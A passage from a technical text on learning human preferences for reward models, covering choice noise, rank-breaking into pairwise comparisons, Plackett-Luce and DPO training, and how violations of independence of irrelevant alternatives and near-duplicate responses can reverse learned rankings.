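A learner can't tell from choices alone whether two people have the same λ. If one person's utility gaps and noise are both twice the other's, the two people will make each choice with the same probability. So a person who chooses more consistently may have stronger preferences or may answer more carefully. The learner can compare their noise levels only by assuming that they have the same utilities.

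Suppose they do, but half of them have λ = 0.5 and the other half λ = 2. For a utility gap of 1, the two groups pick the better alternative 88% and 62% of the time, or 75% overall. For a gap of 3, they pick it 91% of the time overall. A learner that assumes λ = 1 for everyone would infer gaps of 1.11 and 2.28. These are in the right order, but the larger is only about twice the smaller, when the true ratio is three.

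The comparison is easier within one person. If the same alternatives appear in pairs and in larger sets, and the person's utilities stay the same, the learner can fit a separate λ to each kind of question and estimate their ratio. The ratio is worth checking because people seem to choose less well when they see ten options. If λ were twice as high for sets of ten as for pairs, a learner that used a single λ would infer utility gaps from the sets of ten that were half as large as those it inferred from pairs.

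People's mistakes can also be systematic, and then no value of λ describes them well. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating biases such as short-sightedness as softmax noise sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right kind of bias worked better than assuming softmax noise, even when the assumed strength of the bias was somewhat wrong.

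### "Can't tell" answers and response times

Erarslan and colleagues let people give a third answer when they can't tell which of two alternatives is better. In their model, the person perceives the utility difference with normal noise and reports a preference only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold γ, the *just-noticeable difference*. With noise of standard deviation σ on each alternative,

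P(prefer x₁) = Φ((f(x₁) − f(x₂) − γ)/(√2σ))

The probability of preferring x₂ has the same form with the utilities swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "can't tell". If γ = √2σ, a person comparing two equally good alternatives can't tell which is better 68% of the time. With the same γ, if the utilities differ by γ, they pick the better alternative 50% of the time, can't tell 48% of the time and pick the worse one 2% of the time. The threshold γ doesn't determine the scale of f, because multiplying f, σ and γ by the same positive number leaves all three probabilities unchanged.

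Erarslan and colleagues tested a search method based on this model on seven mathematical functions. When the threshold made simulated people indifferent in 10% to 34% of random pairs, learning γ gave better average results on all seven functions than fixing it at zero. On the Branin function, learning γ raised the share of random pairs that the learned utility ordered correctly from 82% to 90%. The test favoured the method, however, because the simulated answers came from the same threshold model. When every answer was a definite preference, an existing method found better solutions.

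Three operators of a machine that makes plant-based meat substitutes also tried the method. Each operator judged about 30 samples, comparing each with the previous one, and answered "can't tell" two to four times. All three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found better ones in a few further attempts. The learned thresholds were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, but with so few "can't tell" answers, they are weak evidence of how the operators differed.

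Response times may also indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to answer faster when the gap in utility is large. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger utility gaps to the faster ones. Sorting within each annotator avoids mistaking a fast worker for someone with strong preferences. With simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61–83% of the data.

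Real response times were not a useful signal when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the connection between response time and strength of preference. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points. Such agreement is a small set of repeated choices, so the most useful signal of strength was again how consistently people chose.

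### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model often doesn't need the right scale. If a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any increasing transformation of the reward leads to the same choice. They therefore propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone, and using the classifier's score as the reward.

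Knowing the order of the utilities isn't enough to choose between actions when outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the mediocre outcome has a utility of 0, the good one 1 and the catastrophe −4. With a 90% chance of the good outcome and a 10% chance of the catastrophe, the risky action has an average utility of 0.5, so it is better than the safe one. If the catastrophe has a utility of −20, the average is −1.1 and the safe action is better, though the order of the outcomes is the same. People would probably never choose the catastrophe in a direct comparison, so their choices would put no limit on how bad it is, and the decision would depend on the prior.

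The scale also matters when developers use the reward to train a language model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The model that maximizes this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward/w), where w is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and w = 1, a reward gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of their combined probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers can undo a uniform change of scale by adjusting w, and a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt cancels out. But adjusting w can't correct a reward model that stretches some gaps more than others.

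## Splitting a choice into pairwise comparisons

*The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) lists several ways in which developers of language models collect preferences. People may pick the best of a group of responses, rank the group, or choose between two responses. The question that people answer doesn't settle how the learner uses the answer, however, and descriptions of preference learning often blur three different procedures:

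- **Pairwise questions.** The person sees two alternatives at a time, and the learner applies the Bradley-Terry model to each answer.
- **Softmax training.** The person picks one of q alternatives, and the learner applies the softmax likelihood to the whole choice.
- **Split training.** The person picks one of q alternatives, but the learner replaces the choice with the pairwise comparisons it implies and applies the Bradley-Terry model to each of them.

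*Rank-breaking* replaces a choice with pairwise comparisons. In an example from *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), choosing a from the set {a, b, c} becomes "a over b" and "a over c". Choosing one winner from q alternatives gives q − 1 pairs, all of which include the winner, but doesn't show the order of the losers. A full ranking gives all q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and partial rankings fall in between. In an example by Fang and colleagues, a person who names their top two out of four, in order, gives five pairs, because only the order of the bottom two is missing.

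### One click is not three separate wins

Suppose a person clicks on image A when images A, B, C and D are on the screen. At λ = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a probability of 0.622 of beating B, 0.731 of beating C and 0.818 of beating D. The product of these probabilities is 0.372, but the softmax probability of the click is 0.455.

The product would be correct for a person who answered three separate questions, with new disturbances each time. In a four-way question, A's utility receives only one disturbance, which affects its comparison with all three other alternatives. If that disturbance is high, A tends to beat all of them. Learning that A beat B therefore raises the probability that it also beat C from 0.731 to 0.814.

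The products for the four possible clicks are 0.372, 0.172, 0.063 and 0.019, which add up to 0.626. The remaining 0.374 is the probability that no image would beat all the others if the six pairs were judged separately. A click always picks one of the four images, so split training assigns more than a third of the probability to outcomes that can't occur.

Titsias (2016), in *One-vs-Each Approximation to Softmax for Scalable Estimation of Probabilities*, proved that the product can never exceed the softmax probability. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the weight of the chosen alternative xᵢ, which gives

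1 / P(choose xᵢ) = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))/λ)

The probability that xᵢ beats xⱼ in a pairwise comparison is 1/(1 + aⱼ), so the inverse of the product of these probabilities is

∏_{j≠i} (1 + aⱼ) = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} aⱼ + (products of two or more of the aⱼ)

Every aⱼ is positive, so the extra terms can only make this expression larger than the previous one. Taking inverses reverses the inequality:

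P(choose xᵢ) ≥ ∏_{j≠i} P(xᵢ beats xⱼ)

This is the *one-vs-each bound*. The two sides are equal only for q = 2, where there are no extra terms. For image A, the three values of aⱼ are 0.607, 0.368 and 0.223, so the inverse of the softmax probability is 2.198 and the inverse of the product is 2.688.

Splitting the choice only partly gives a value between the softmax probability and the full pairwise product. If the learner treats the click on A as a win over B and C together and a separate win over D, the product is 0.506 × 0.818, or 0.414. The gap between the softmax probability and the full product can be much wider than in this example. With nine equally good alternatives, each has a softmax probability of 1/9, but the product of eight even pairwise comparisons is 1/256.

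Titsias developed the bound for problems with tens of thousands of categories or more, where the sum in the softmax formula takes too long to compute. The logarithm of the product is a sum over rivals, so a program can use a few randomly selected rivals at each training step and still follow the right gradient on average. With four images on a screen, the softmax sum takes almost no time to compute, so speed is no reason to avoid it. The bound can also be used to approximate posteriors.

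### Why split training can still find the right utilities

The split likelihood gives the wrong probability for each click, but it can still lead to the right utilities. Among the questions where the person picked either A or B from the four images, A's share of the picks is 0.622, which because of IIA is the same as its probability of beating B in a pairwise comparison. Split training compares A with B only in these questions, because it never compares two unpicked images. The recorded comparisons between A and B therefore follow the Bradley-Terry model, as do those for every other pair.

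At the true utilities, the gradient for each pair is zero on average, even if the choice sets differ from question to question. The split log-likelihood is also concave, so as long as the comparisons connect all the alternatives, the utilities that maximize it are a *consistent* estimate, meaning that they approach the true utilities as the data grow.

Titsias found an even closer match when everyone chooses from the same set and each alternative has its own freely adjustable utility. Suppose that 100 people each pick one of the four images, and A, B, C and D receive 45, 28, 17 and 10 clicks. Softmax training puts the gap between A and B at λ ln(45/28), or about 0.47λ. Split training gives exactly the same gap, because A beats B in 45 of its comparisons and B beats A in 28. Titsias also ran a test with 200 data points and five categories in which the scores were linear functions of an input.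 There the two methods gave slightly different parameters, which he describes as remarkably close.

Full rankings also give consistent estimates if the learner uses every pair. Under the Plackett-Luce model, A ranks above B with the Bradley-Terry probability, wherever the two appear in the ranking. Han and Xu (2023) show in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* that the resulting utilities make the average predicted rank of each alternative equal its average observed rank. Matching average ranks is a sensible way to fit utilities even if the pairs depend on each other.

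Using only some of the pairs can introduce a bias. Suppose people rank images A, B and C at λ = 1, so A should beat C 73% of the time. If the learner keeps only pairs that are adjacent in each ranking, A beats C in 68% of their recorded comparisons, because this drops the rankings in which B comes between them, and A usually leads in those. If the learner keeps only the top and bottom of each ranking, A beats C in 82% of their recorded comparisons. The learner would underestimate the gap between A and C in the first case and overestimate it in the second, and more data would not correct either error.

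### How much splitting overstates the evidence

The curvature of the log-likelihood indicates how precise the utility estimates appear to be. Training on the split pairs overstates this precision because it treats the pairs as independent, even though they all share the winner's single random disturbance.

To find the size of the error, take two alternatives xᵢ and xⱼ from the same choice set, with softmax probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ. In the softmax curvature matrix, the entry that links them has size pᵢpⱼ/λ². Split training records a comparison between them only if one of them wins, which has probability pᵢ + pⱼ. In that comparison, xᵢ wins with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), so the curvature is pᵢpⱼ/((pᵢ + pⱼ)²λ²). Multiplying the curvature by the probability that the comparison occurs gives

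pᵢpⱼ / ((pᵢ + pⱼ)λ²)

This off-diagonal entry is 1/(pᵢ + pⱼ) times the corresponding softmax entry. If all q alternatives have equal utility, then pᵢ + pⱼ = 2/q, so the factor is q/2. Each row of both matrices sums to zero, so the same factor applies to the diagonal entries, and the split loss counts q/2 times the true information. With four such alternatives, this has the same effect as counting every choice twice, and the error bars are too narrow by a factor of √2.

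The gradient changes by the same factor when the utilities are equal. Each comparison then has a predicted probability of 1/2, so the winner's gradient is (q − 1)/(2λ) under split training and (q − 1)/(qλ) under softmax training. Each loser's gradient also grows by a factor of q/2. Dividing the split loss by q/2 would therefore correct the gradient in this case.

No single divisor works when the utilities differ. For the four images at λ = 1, the factor is 1.4 for the link between A and B but 3.7 for the link between C and D. Split training therefore overstates certainty most for pairs of unpopular alternatives. When q is greater than two, it always overstates certainty, because pᵢ + pⱼ is below one.

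For full rankings at equal utilities and λ = 1, the split gradient for an alternative is (q + 1)/2 minus its rank, which has a variance of (q² − 1)/12 between rankings. If the pairs were independent, this variance would equal the curvature, which is (q − 1)/4. The actual variance is (q + 1)/3 times the curvature, so the learner overstates the precision of its estimate by that factor.

| Alternatives shown | Pairs from one winner | Overstated precision, one winner | Pairs from a full ranking | Overstated precision, full ranking |
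|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 8 | 4.5 | 36 | 3.33 |

This matters most to a learner that combines the choices with a prior. In the earlier example with one landscape and three portraits, a click on the landscape raised the probability that the person is a landscape lover from 0.5 to 0.875. A learner that splits the click into three pairwise comparisons multiplies three win probabilities, each 7/8 for a landscape lover and 1/4 for a portrait lover, and raises the probability to 0.977. If the person then picks a portrait in a second question, the correct probability is 0.7, but the learner that splits choices gets 0.877.

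A simple way to use pairs without double counting is to keep only the winner and one randomly selected loser from each question. Each question then contributes one comparison, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the error bars reflect the actual uncertainty. But discarding the other pairs loses information. When all the alternatives have equal utility, this method retains two-thirds of the information in a choice among four alternatives and 56% of that in a choice among nine.

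For full rankings, Han and Xu correct the error bars without discarding any pairs. They calculate how much the gradient actually varies, which requires only the probabilities of outcomes among two or three alternatives at a time. The corresponding formula for the full Plackett-Luce likelihood involves every possible order of the choice set. They estimate that it takes 720 times as much computation for sets of eight, and they didn't attempt it for full rankings in an analysis of horse races with 14 runners. This computation is for the error bars, and evaluating the Plackett-Luce likelihood of a single observed ranking of q alternatives takes only q − 1 softmax terms.

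### Full likelihood or all pairs

Splitting also loses some accuracy, because the pairs in a ranking are not equally informative and the split loss weights them as if they were independent. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed the split loss for reward models in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. In their setting, a person sees a prompt and q responses and ranks the responses according to the Plackett-Luce model. The reward is linear in d known features of the prompt and response, so the learner only has to find the d weights. In a language model, these features could be the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer.

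Zhu and colleagues compared two estimators. One maximises the Plackett-Luce likelihood of each ranking, and the other splits each ranking into q(q − 1)/2 pairs and maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood. They proved that both converge to the true weights. For split training with n rankings, and leaving out a term for regularization, the error is with probability at least 1 − δ no larger than a constant times

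√((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

The constant depends on the range of possible rewards. The error is measured only in directions in which the features of the compared responses differ, because comparisons provide no information about other directions.

Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood has the same form with an extra factor of q² (q⁴ inside the square root). Taken literally, this would make the guarantee 16 times weaker for rankings of four alternatives and 81 times weaker for rankings of nine. They attribute the factor to a loose proof. An upper bound only limits how bad an estimator can be, so comparing two bounds doesn't show which estimator is better.

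As n grows, the errors of both estimators approach normal distributions, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood also had lower error as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine alternatives than for rankings of four.

The full likelihood's advantage may still be small in practice. When all alternatives have equal utility, Han and Xu's formulas imply that the split estimate has about 6% more variance than the full-likelihood estimate for rankings of four alternatives, and 14% more for rankings of nine. Collecting that many more rankings could make up the difference. In their simulations, the split estimate's standard deviation was only slightly larger than the full-likelihood estimate's, and they recommend splitting as a practical way to measure uncertainty.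 These comparisons assume that the Plackett-Luce model is correct.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a consistent estimate can still lead to poor decisions. In an example with four possible actions, always taking the action with the highest estimated reward gives an average loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner collects, because the data rarely cover some of the actions. They propose choosing the action with the highest reward under a pessimistic estimate, which penalises actions that the data cover poorly. Basing this penalty on the curvature of the split loss would make it too small.

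### From four-way choices to rankings in language-model training

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model on four-way choices by maximising the logarithm of the softmax probability of each chosen option. (The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign that would make it a loss to minimise.) They went through the labels only once, to avoid overfitting to a small dataset.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that follows instructions. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

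At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They attribute this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same labeling task. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so a single pass could update the model on the same text eight times. The researchers fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaging their loss. The model then processed each response once instead of once per pair, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

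Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs gives every ranking the weight of a single comparison. This prevents long rankings from dominating the loss, but it overcorrects for double counting. At equal utilities, a ranking of four responses carries as much information as about 3.8 separate pairwise answers, and a ranking of nine as much as about 12.3. Developers can offset a uniform change in weight by adjusting the learning rate, but long rankings still count for too little relative to short ones.

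Splitting rankings into pairs for training worked well enough for InstructGPT. When one group of labelers at a time was held out of training, the reward models predicted that group's preferences 69.6% of the time. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These figures don't show whether training with the full ranking likelihood would have done better.

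Grouping the pairs by prompt is still common. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), all the comparisons from one prompt typically go in the same batch, and their losses are averaged. Two other overviews, *LLM Post-Training* (2025) and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), present the Plackett-Luce loss as an option for training a reward model on rankings.

### Rankings without a separate reward model

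Developers can also use preferences to train a language model without first fitting a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula given earlier for the best model under the usual training objective: the original probability of each response times exp(reward/w), rescaled, where w is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Solving for the reward gives

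reward(x) = w ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) + a constant for the prompt

Here π(x) is the probability the trained model gives to response x, and π₀(x) is the probability the original model gives to it. The constant is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. The learner can therefore replace the utility with w ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) and adjust the language model itself to make the observed preferences more probable.

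The constant also cancels in every softmax stage of the Plackett-Luce model, so the method works for full rankings. Suppose w = 1 and training has doubled the probability of one response, left a second unchanged and halved that of a third. Their softmax weights are 2, 1 and 0.5. The probability of ranking them in this order is 2/3.5 × 1/1.5, or 0.381, compared with 1/6 before training. With only two responses, the loss is the same as in the pairwise version.

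According to Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, most existing methods and analyses use pairwise data, although many modern datasets contain several responses to each prompt. They argue for training on the whole ranking because it is more informative than any single pair taken from it. This is a strong argument against keeping only one pair per prompt, but a weaker one against using all the pairs, since at equal utilities the six pairs from a ranking of four retain about 94% of the information.

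Recorded rankings can also be wrong, for example because annotators are inconsistent or two responses are nearly tied. Wu and colleagues address this with a loss that combines two Plackett-Luce terms, one for the recorded ranking, with weight 1 − ρ, and one for the ranking that is least probable under the current model, with weight ρ. There are q! possible rankings of q responses, but the least probable one orders them from lowest score to highest, so the program can find it by sorting. In experiments on language models, this loss largely preserved performance when the rankings were clean and improved it when they were noisy. It helped most when the errors severely affected the top of the ranking.

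## When another option changes the odds between the first two

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the softmax likelihood takes over from Luce's rule, requires that for any alternatives x and y, and any choice sets S and T that contain both of them,

P(x from S) / P(y from S) = P(x from T) / P(y from T)

Softmax always satisfies this condition. Within one choice set, the probabilities of x and y have the same denominator, which cancels when we take their ratio. The ratio is therefore exp((f(x) − f(y))/λ), which doesn't depend on any other alternative. Adding a new alternative lowers the probabilities of x and y by the same fraction.

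### Near-duplicates

In the standard example from economics, a commuter is equally likely to drive to work or take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its color. The two buses have equal utility, and IIA keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, so softmax gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3. The predicted probability of driving therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the commuter has gained only a choice of bus color. A more sensible prediction is that the car stays at 1/2 and the two buses share the rest.

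*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with text. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's preferences.) People choose among three messages, "dog", "cat" and "feline", each a guess at their favourite pet. If half of them prefer dogs, half prefer cats, and the cat lovers don't care which word they get, the messages receive 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the choices. The odds of "dog" over "cat" are even when only those two are on offer, but 2 to 1 when "feline" is added. A learner that fits softmax to the three-way choices would give "dog" a utility λ ln 2 (about 0.69λ) higher than "cat", and would predict that people choose "dog" two-thirds of the time when only those two are on offer.

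The error comes from the assumption in the Gumbel derivation that the disturbances are independent. A commuter who feels like taking the bus this morning feels that way about both buses, but softmax treats each bus as having a separate disturbance. As with Yellott's tray of identical drinks, adding the extra copy raises the probability of choosing a bus as much as increasing the utility of a single bus by λ ln 2 would.

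A group can violate IIA even when each member satisfies it. When offered a landscape and three portraits, the earlier landscape lovers chose the landscape with probability 0.7 and the portrait lovers with probability 0.1, and both split their other choices equally among the portraits. Both types follow softmax. In an equal mix of the two, the landscape gets 40% of the choices and each portrait 20%, so the odds of the landscape over a given portrait are 2 to 1. If the group sees only the landscape and one portrait, the odds are 9 to 7. An average of two softmax models is generally not a softmax model, so IIA is likely to fail whenever a learner pools answers from people whose tastes differ systematically.

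### Rectangles and decoys

Individuals also violate IIA, even when they choose between things they don't care about. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood et al. (2013) repeatedly asked 53 students to pick the largest of three rectangles, without telling them whether they were right. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes. The third was a decoy, similar in shape to one of them but slightly smaller.

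In the trials with the most effective type of decoy, students picked the decoy only 3% or 4% of the time, but its presence helped the rectangle it resembled. Students chose that rectangle over the other, equally large one by 56% to 41% when the decoy resembled one rectangle, and by 51% to 45% when it resembled the other. Moving the decoy therefore changed which rectangle students chose more often, whereas IIA requires the odds between the two to stay the same. Psychologists call this the *attraction effect*. It was clearest when the decoy was smaller than the rectangle it resembled along that rectangle's shorter side. When the decoy was smaller along the longer side, the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.

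In a second experiment, with 62 students, the third rectangle resembled one of the others and was just as large. The students chose the rectangle without a lookalike more often than the one with a lookalike, and 69% of them showed this pattern. This *similarity effect* is a laboratory version of the red bus example. Trueblood et al. report that in the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1972 experiments, all eight participants showed the effect when choosing among gambles, six of eight when choosing among candidates, and only three of eight in a perceptual task.

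The attraction effect rules out not only softmax but any model in which each alternative has a fixed strength, and its probability rises with its own strength and falls with the strength of every other alternative in the set. If X and Y are the two large rectangles, X wins more often beside its own decoy than beside Y's, so X's decoy must be the weaker of the two. But Y also wins more often beside its own decoy, so Y's decoy must be the weaker, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for a probit model with independent noise of equal size, so replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise would not help.

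These shifts were modest, and the students faced no consequences for their answers. Adding a similar option makes people choose the existing one less often if the two are equally good, but more often if the new one is slightly worse. A learner that corrected only for similarity would therefore sometimes increase its error.

### A majority that loses

Xu and colleagues show that near-duplicates can distort a utility gap and even make a reward model prefer what most people dislike. Their model population has two types of people, who choose among responses from two categories. Type 1 people like category 1, and type 2 people like category 2. Each person picks at random from the available responses in the category they like, or from all the available responses if none are in that category.

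Let p be the share of type 1 people and z the probability that a response drawn for the choice set belongs to category 1. The reward model follows softmax and has one utility for each category. Xu and colleagues prove that for q of three or more, and with enough data, it ranks category 1 below category 2 whenever p is less than

F(z) = (z − z^q) / (1 − z^q − (1 − z)^q)

This formula comes from the gradient of the softmax log-likelihood. When the two categories have equal utilities, softmax predicts a pick from category 1 with probability equal to that category's share of the choice set. F(z) is the average of this share over the choice sets that contain both categories, since the other sets carry no information about which category is better. In the mixed sets, people pick from category 1 with probability p. The gradient for category 1's utility is the observed picks from that category minus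 the predicted ones, so if p is below F(z), training lowers that utility. Because the log-likelihood is concave, the best fit also gives category 1 the lower utility.

Suppose 60% of people like category 1, and a language model that already favours it generates category 1 responses 80% of the time.

| Alternatives shown (q) | F(0.8) | Category with the higher learned utility, at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
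| 2 | 0.5 | Category 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.663 | Category 2 |
| 10 | 0.776 | Category 2 |

With pairs, F is 0.5 for every z, so the majority always wins. With three alternatives, p lies exactly on the boundary and the two categories tie, so their order in a finite dataset is random. With four, the reward model ranks the category preferred by the 40% higher. As q grows, F approaches z, so a popular category eventually loses if its share of supporters is smaller than its share of the responses.

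A language model that produces more of what people like therefore makes the reversal more likely. If it produced both categories equally often, F would be 0.5 for every q and the majority would win.

In Xu and colleagues' simulations, language models trained on choices between pairs produced category 1 almost exclusively, while those trained on choices from larger sets produced category 2 almost exclusively. Xu and colleagues prove the same result for direct preference optimization. The switch is so complete partly because their training objective gives the penalty for moving away from the original model less weight relative to the reward as the dataset grows. If that relative weight stayed fixed, the trained model would produce more of category 2 but still some of category 1, although the reward model would still rank the two categories in the wrong order.

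### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues tested whether real text causes the same problem by having two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" many times. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", and GPT-4 a longer answer with some background. One training set had 800 choices, each between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer. The other had 800 choices, each among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers.

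The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. They asked it to pick the best answer, 30% of the time as someone who wanted a concise answer and 70% of the time as someone who wanted to learn more. It chose answers from GPT-4 about 70% of the time, whether it had two answers to choose from or four.

They then trained a reward model on each dataset, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2, and tested each model on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, which is close to the best possible because the simulated annotators disagreed 30% of the time. The model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

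GPT-3.5's share was 30% in pairs and stayed at about 30% when it faced three answers from GPT-4, which received about 23% each. If IIA held, its share would have fallen to 12.5%, since its odds against each GPT-4 answer would have stayed at 3 to 7. (A similar illustration in the paper wrongly has GPT-3.5's share rising under IIA.) Softmax can match the four-way shares only by giving GPT-3.5 the higher utility.

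The experiment shows that a reward model of realistic design can learn the reversal from ordinary text, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in practice. It used one factual question, and its annotators were one language model following two instructions, which probably made the two tastes more distinct than they would be among real people. Every set of four also had the same uneven mix of answers from the two models. If each set had contained two answers from each model, each GPT-3.5 answer would have received about 15% of the choices and each GPT-4 answer about 35%, and softmax training would have recovered the 70% preference for GPT-4.

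### Changing the question or changing the loss

Xu and colleagues suggest that turning each four-way choice into pairwise comparisons might give more robust results, but they did not test this. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, uses their set of one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. It assumes that 70% of annotators prefer GPT-4's style, 30% prefer GPT-3.5's, and none has a preference among GPT-4's three answers.

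If 100 annotators each pick one answer, the 30 who pick GPT-3.5's answer each give it three wins over GPT-4, for a total of 90. The 70 who pick one of GPT-4's answers each give GPT-4 one win over GPT-3.5, because their other two comparisons are between GPT-4 answers. GPT-3.5 therefore wins 90 of 160 comparisons, or 56.25%. Softmax training gives the same figure, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.233). Keeping the winner and one random loser doesn't change this percentage either, since it reduces both counts by the same factor.

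Now suppose the annotators rank all four answers. The 70 who prefer GPT-4 each rank its three answers above GPT-3.5's, which gives GPT-4 three wins per annotator. The other 30 each rank GPT-3.5's answer first, which gives GPT-3.5 three wins per annotator. GPT-4 wins 210 of the 300 comparisons between the two models, or 70%, which matches the share of annotators who prefer it.

The Plackett-Luce model, fitted to the same rankings, also puts GPT-4 ahead but exaggerates its lead. Let GPT-3.5's answer have weight 1 and each of GPT-4's weight w. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives

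2.1 = 3w/(1 + 3w) + 0.7 × [2w/(1 + 2w) + w/(1 + w)]

The solution is w ≈ 3.92 for GPT-4's weight relative to GPT-3.5, so the predicted probability that GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 is 3.92/4.92, or about 0.80. When answers from GPT-4 take first, second and third place, the model treats each place as a separate choice with new random disturbances, even though the same preference of the annotator determined all three.

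| What annotators do | How the learner trains | Predicted probability that GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | Bradley-Terry | 0.70 |
| Pick one of four | Softmax | 0.44 |
| Pick one of four | Split into pairs | 0.44 |
| Rank all four | Split into all pairs | 0.70 |
| Rank all four | Plackett-Luce | 0.80 |

The question that annotators answer matters more here than the loss function. A single pick doesn't record that people who chose one of GPT-4's answers also liked the other two better than GPT-3.5's, and splitting the pick into pairs can't recover this. As noted earlier, the full ranking likelihood makes slightly better use of the data if the Plackett-Luce model is correct. But the model is wrong for this population, and the table shows that splitting the rankings into pairs gives a more accurate answer.

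### Duplicates in pairwise data

Pairwise questions avoid this reversal, but a utility function fitted to many pairs can still reverse the order of two options when the dataset gains another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the dataset contains only red and blue, blue wins three to two. If each person compares all three pairs, red has seven wins, blue six and green two, and the Bradley-Terry model ranks red first. The fitted utilities predict that red beats blue about 58% of the time, although 60% of the people prefer blue.

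This happens because, when people have compared every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks alternatives by their total number of wins, as does the *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule. Red wins five comparisons with green, but blue wins only three. If everyone's choices came from a single softmax model, adding green would not change the true gap between red and blue. When the group is divided, no single set of utilities fits all three pairs, and the best compromise depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

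This weakness can make a reward model sensitive to near-duplicates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-copy of an existing alternative to the dataset can substantially change the rewards learned by the standard method, which fits a reward model with a penalty on large rewards. In the paper's experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotators, who placed different importance on food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance received the highest average reward when the model was trained on the original dataset, but descriptions of art did after the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions.

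Their remedy weights each alternative by the share of the space of possible alternatives that lies closer to it than to any other alternative in the dataset. A near-copy then splits the original's weight instead of adding to it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this makes the rewards stable if similar alternatives have similar utility for every annotator. The rewards hardly moved in the Paris test. But the result depends on a good measure of distance between texts. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas a typical dataset has one comparison per response. Procaccia and colleagues say they don't know how common harmful near-copies are in practice.

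Some training methods are sensitive to duplicates even with a single pair per question. *Inclusive learning*, which Xu and colleagues also examine, uses the language model's own probability for a response as its softmax weight. If 60% of people prefer one idea to another, each wording of the popular idea should be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. But if the popular idea has 10 wordings and the other has 100, the model expresses the popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour ideas that take many words, because these can be phrased in more ways.

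### Models that relax the assumption

*Mixed logit* keeps the softmax rule for each person but lets utilities vary between people. With two types, in shares p₁ and p₂ and with weights a and b, the formula in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) is

P(choose xᵢ) = p₁ aᵢ/Σⱼ aⱼ + p₂ bᵢ/Σⱼ bⱼ

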